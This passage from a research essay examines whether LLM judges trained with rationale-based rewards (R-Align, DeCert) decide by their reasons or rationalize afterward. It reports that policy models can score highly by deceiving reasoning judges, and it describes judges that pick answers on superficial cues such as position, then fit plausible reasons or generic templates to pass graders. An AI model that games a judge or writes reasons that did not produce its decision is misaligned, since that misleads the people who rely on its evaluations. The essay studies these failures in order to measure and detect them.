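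The model trained with the bonus also did better on Arena Hard v2. Against a model trained by the verdict-only judge, it won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four evaluating models. Its lead was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the evaluator but less than 6 with two of the others. It wrote shorter answers, so the evaluators weren't simply rewarding length.

Arena Hard scores warrant some caution because Liu, Yu and colleagues found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) that models trained by reasoning judges can score highly by deceiving the judges. R-Align's mathematics results are less vulnerable to this because each problem has a known answer.

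*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also tested whether the critiques were useful for revising answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers under instructions to follow only the critique. With critiques from the bonus-trained judge, 87.2% of the revised programs passed the HumanEval+ coding tests, compared with 82.3% with critiques from the verdict-only judge. Both judges critiqued answers chosen by the same judge, so the difference probably comes from the critiques. The test doesn't show whether the judge relied on its critiques to reach its verdict.

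### Matching reasons and deciding reasons

All three rewards depend on whether the judge's reasons resemble someone else's, not on whether those reasons produced the verdict. A judge could choose Answer A without carefully comparing the two answers, then list the faults that experts usually find in answers like B, and still earn the full reward whenever A was the right choice.

On PPE Preference, the 14B judge's spurious correctness was 45.7% after verdict-only training and 26.9% after R-Align, while accuracy was 65.7% after both. This would be expected if training had changed the explanations but not the decisions, although equal accuracy can hide different verdicts on individual pairs. The failed experiment with reasons alone is stronger evidence, since it showed that a judge can learn to write reasons that match the experts' and then not follow them. Multiplying the reasons score by the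 verdict score makes the reasons and the verdict agree, but they would also agree if the judge chose first and fitted its reasons to the choice.

A test by another team also supports the objection. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of the answers in HelpSteer3 pairs. The 8B R-Align judge changed its verdict on 27.8% of the pairs, and the untrained Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 32.1%. Reasons about the answers' content can't explain those changes, though some may be random because both models sampled their outputs.

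The best evidence that a judge's reasons affect its verdicts comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained two judges with the same starting model, pipeline and labels. The one rewarded for its reasons was much better at choosing answers on JudgeBench, which was not part of its training data. If the reasons had no effect on the verdicts, better reasons should not have led to better verdicts. Wang and colleagues conclude that this judge learned to check code properly instead of relying on superficial cues.

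This is good evidence that the reward improved the judge's decisions, but it doesn't show that the written reasons improved them. Learning to write about faults may make a model better at noticing them as it reads the answers, before it writes anything. Its rationale could then be faithful even though the verdict came first. But a judge that chose answer A because of its position and wrote the same rationale would earn the same reward.

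The judge might also learn a new template. Instead of "Answer A is more accurate and helpful", it could write "Answer B fails to meet the user's requirement, as shown by..." and add any quotation. A grader that looks for specific faults might accept many such reasons. The weak result on creative writing also shows that what the judge learned did not transfer well to other experts' comments.

### Grading the argument without a reference

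Sun and colleagues share the concern that a rationale can resemble a reference and still be wrong, or differ from it and be right. Their method, DeCert, uses no reference rationale and gives each rationale three scores:

- **Soundness:** whether its claims are true of the answers and its conclusions follow from them.
- **Coverage:** whether it deals with the important differences, which another model lists without seeing the rationale.
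- **Decision support:** whether its verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the three check scores multiplied together, so a rationale that completely fails one check scores zero. In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel a certain distance. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours, and Answer B gives about five minutes. Two rationales choose A, but the one that calls B's five minutes factually correct scores 0.49, while the one that identifies the error scores 0.98.

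To test the scores, Sun and colleagues damaged rationales in known ways. When they reversed the verdict and left the reasons unchanged, the soundness score detected only 1.0% of the changes, but the decision support score detected 95.5%. The same contradiction between reasons and verdict appeared when Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons alone. The combined score detected 89.5% of invented evidence and 67.4% of cases with missing key issues. It also fell noticeably in about a fifth of the cases where they had only added true but irrelevant details.

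Sun and colleagues trained their judges without reinforcement learning, by having them imitate the best-scoring outputs and then learn from pairs of better and worse outputs. In about 3,000 of these pairs, both verdicts were correct and only the rationales differed in quality. Adding these pairs raised the match with human reasons, measured by average precision, from 22.1% to 26.2%, even though the training used no human reasons. It also raised accuracy in both answer orders on JudgeBench from 39.1% to 42.6%.

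Sun and colleagues then edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important fact changed. DeCert raised the share of rationales whose assessment changed to match the edit, from 64.5% to 88.9% for a judge built on Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for one built on Qwen. This is good evidence that the rationales don't follow a fixed template, but a judge that decides first and then rereads the answers to find reasons would pass the same test. They say their results don't establish that the rationales reflect how the judge decided.

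### Measurements that would separate the cases

An edit test can detect a template if researchers check the verdict as well as the reasons. For example, if they change Answer B's advice from "up to ten a day" to "never give grapes to a dog", a judge that uses a template may still call the advice dangerous. Researchers can also show the grader rationales that the judge wrote for other pairs. If the grader accepts many of them, it is rewarding phrases that fit anything.

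Researchers could test whether the written reasons affect the verdict by training two judges from the same model, one rewarded only for its verdicts and the other for its reasons as well. They could then replace each judge's rationale with one that supports the opposite verdict, as described earlier. If rewarding the reasons makes them affect the verdict more, the second judge should follow the replacement more often, at least on pairs where the replacement's claims are true.

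*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tests how a verdict affects its justification, using fact-checking models that can fill in text in any order. The researchers set the verdict to a wrong answer and let the model write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the correct answer. A judge that has learned to produce acceptable reasons for any choice should contradict a wrong verdict less often. In a separate test, the model's verdict depended strongly on its justification, even though the model had settled on a verdict within the first few steps. A model can therefore decide early and still depend on its justification, so a study of judges would have to measure both.

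Neither test would reveal a judge that reacts to an irrelevant feature of the answers and then relies on honest-looking reasons to confirm its choice. Detecting such a judge requires cue tests like those of Tapwal and colleagues. Their Proof-Before-Preference procedure made verdicts more stable through prompting alone, so it would be a useful baseline for any reward meant to do the same.
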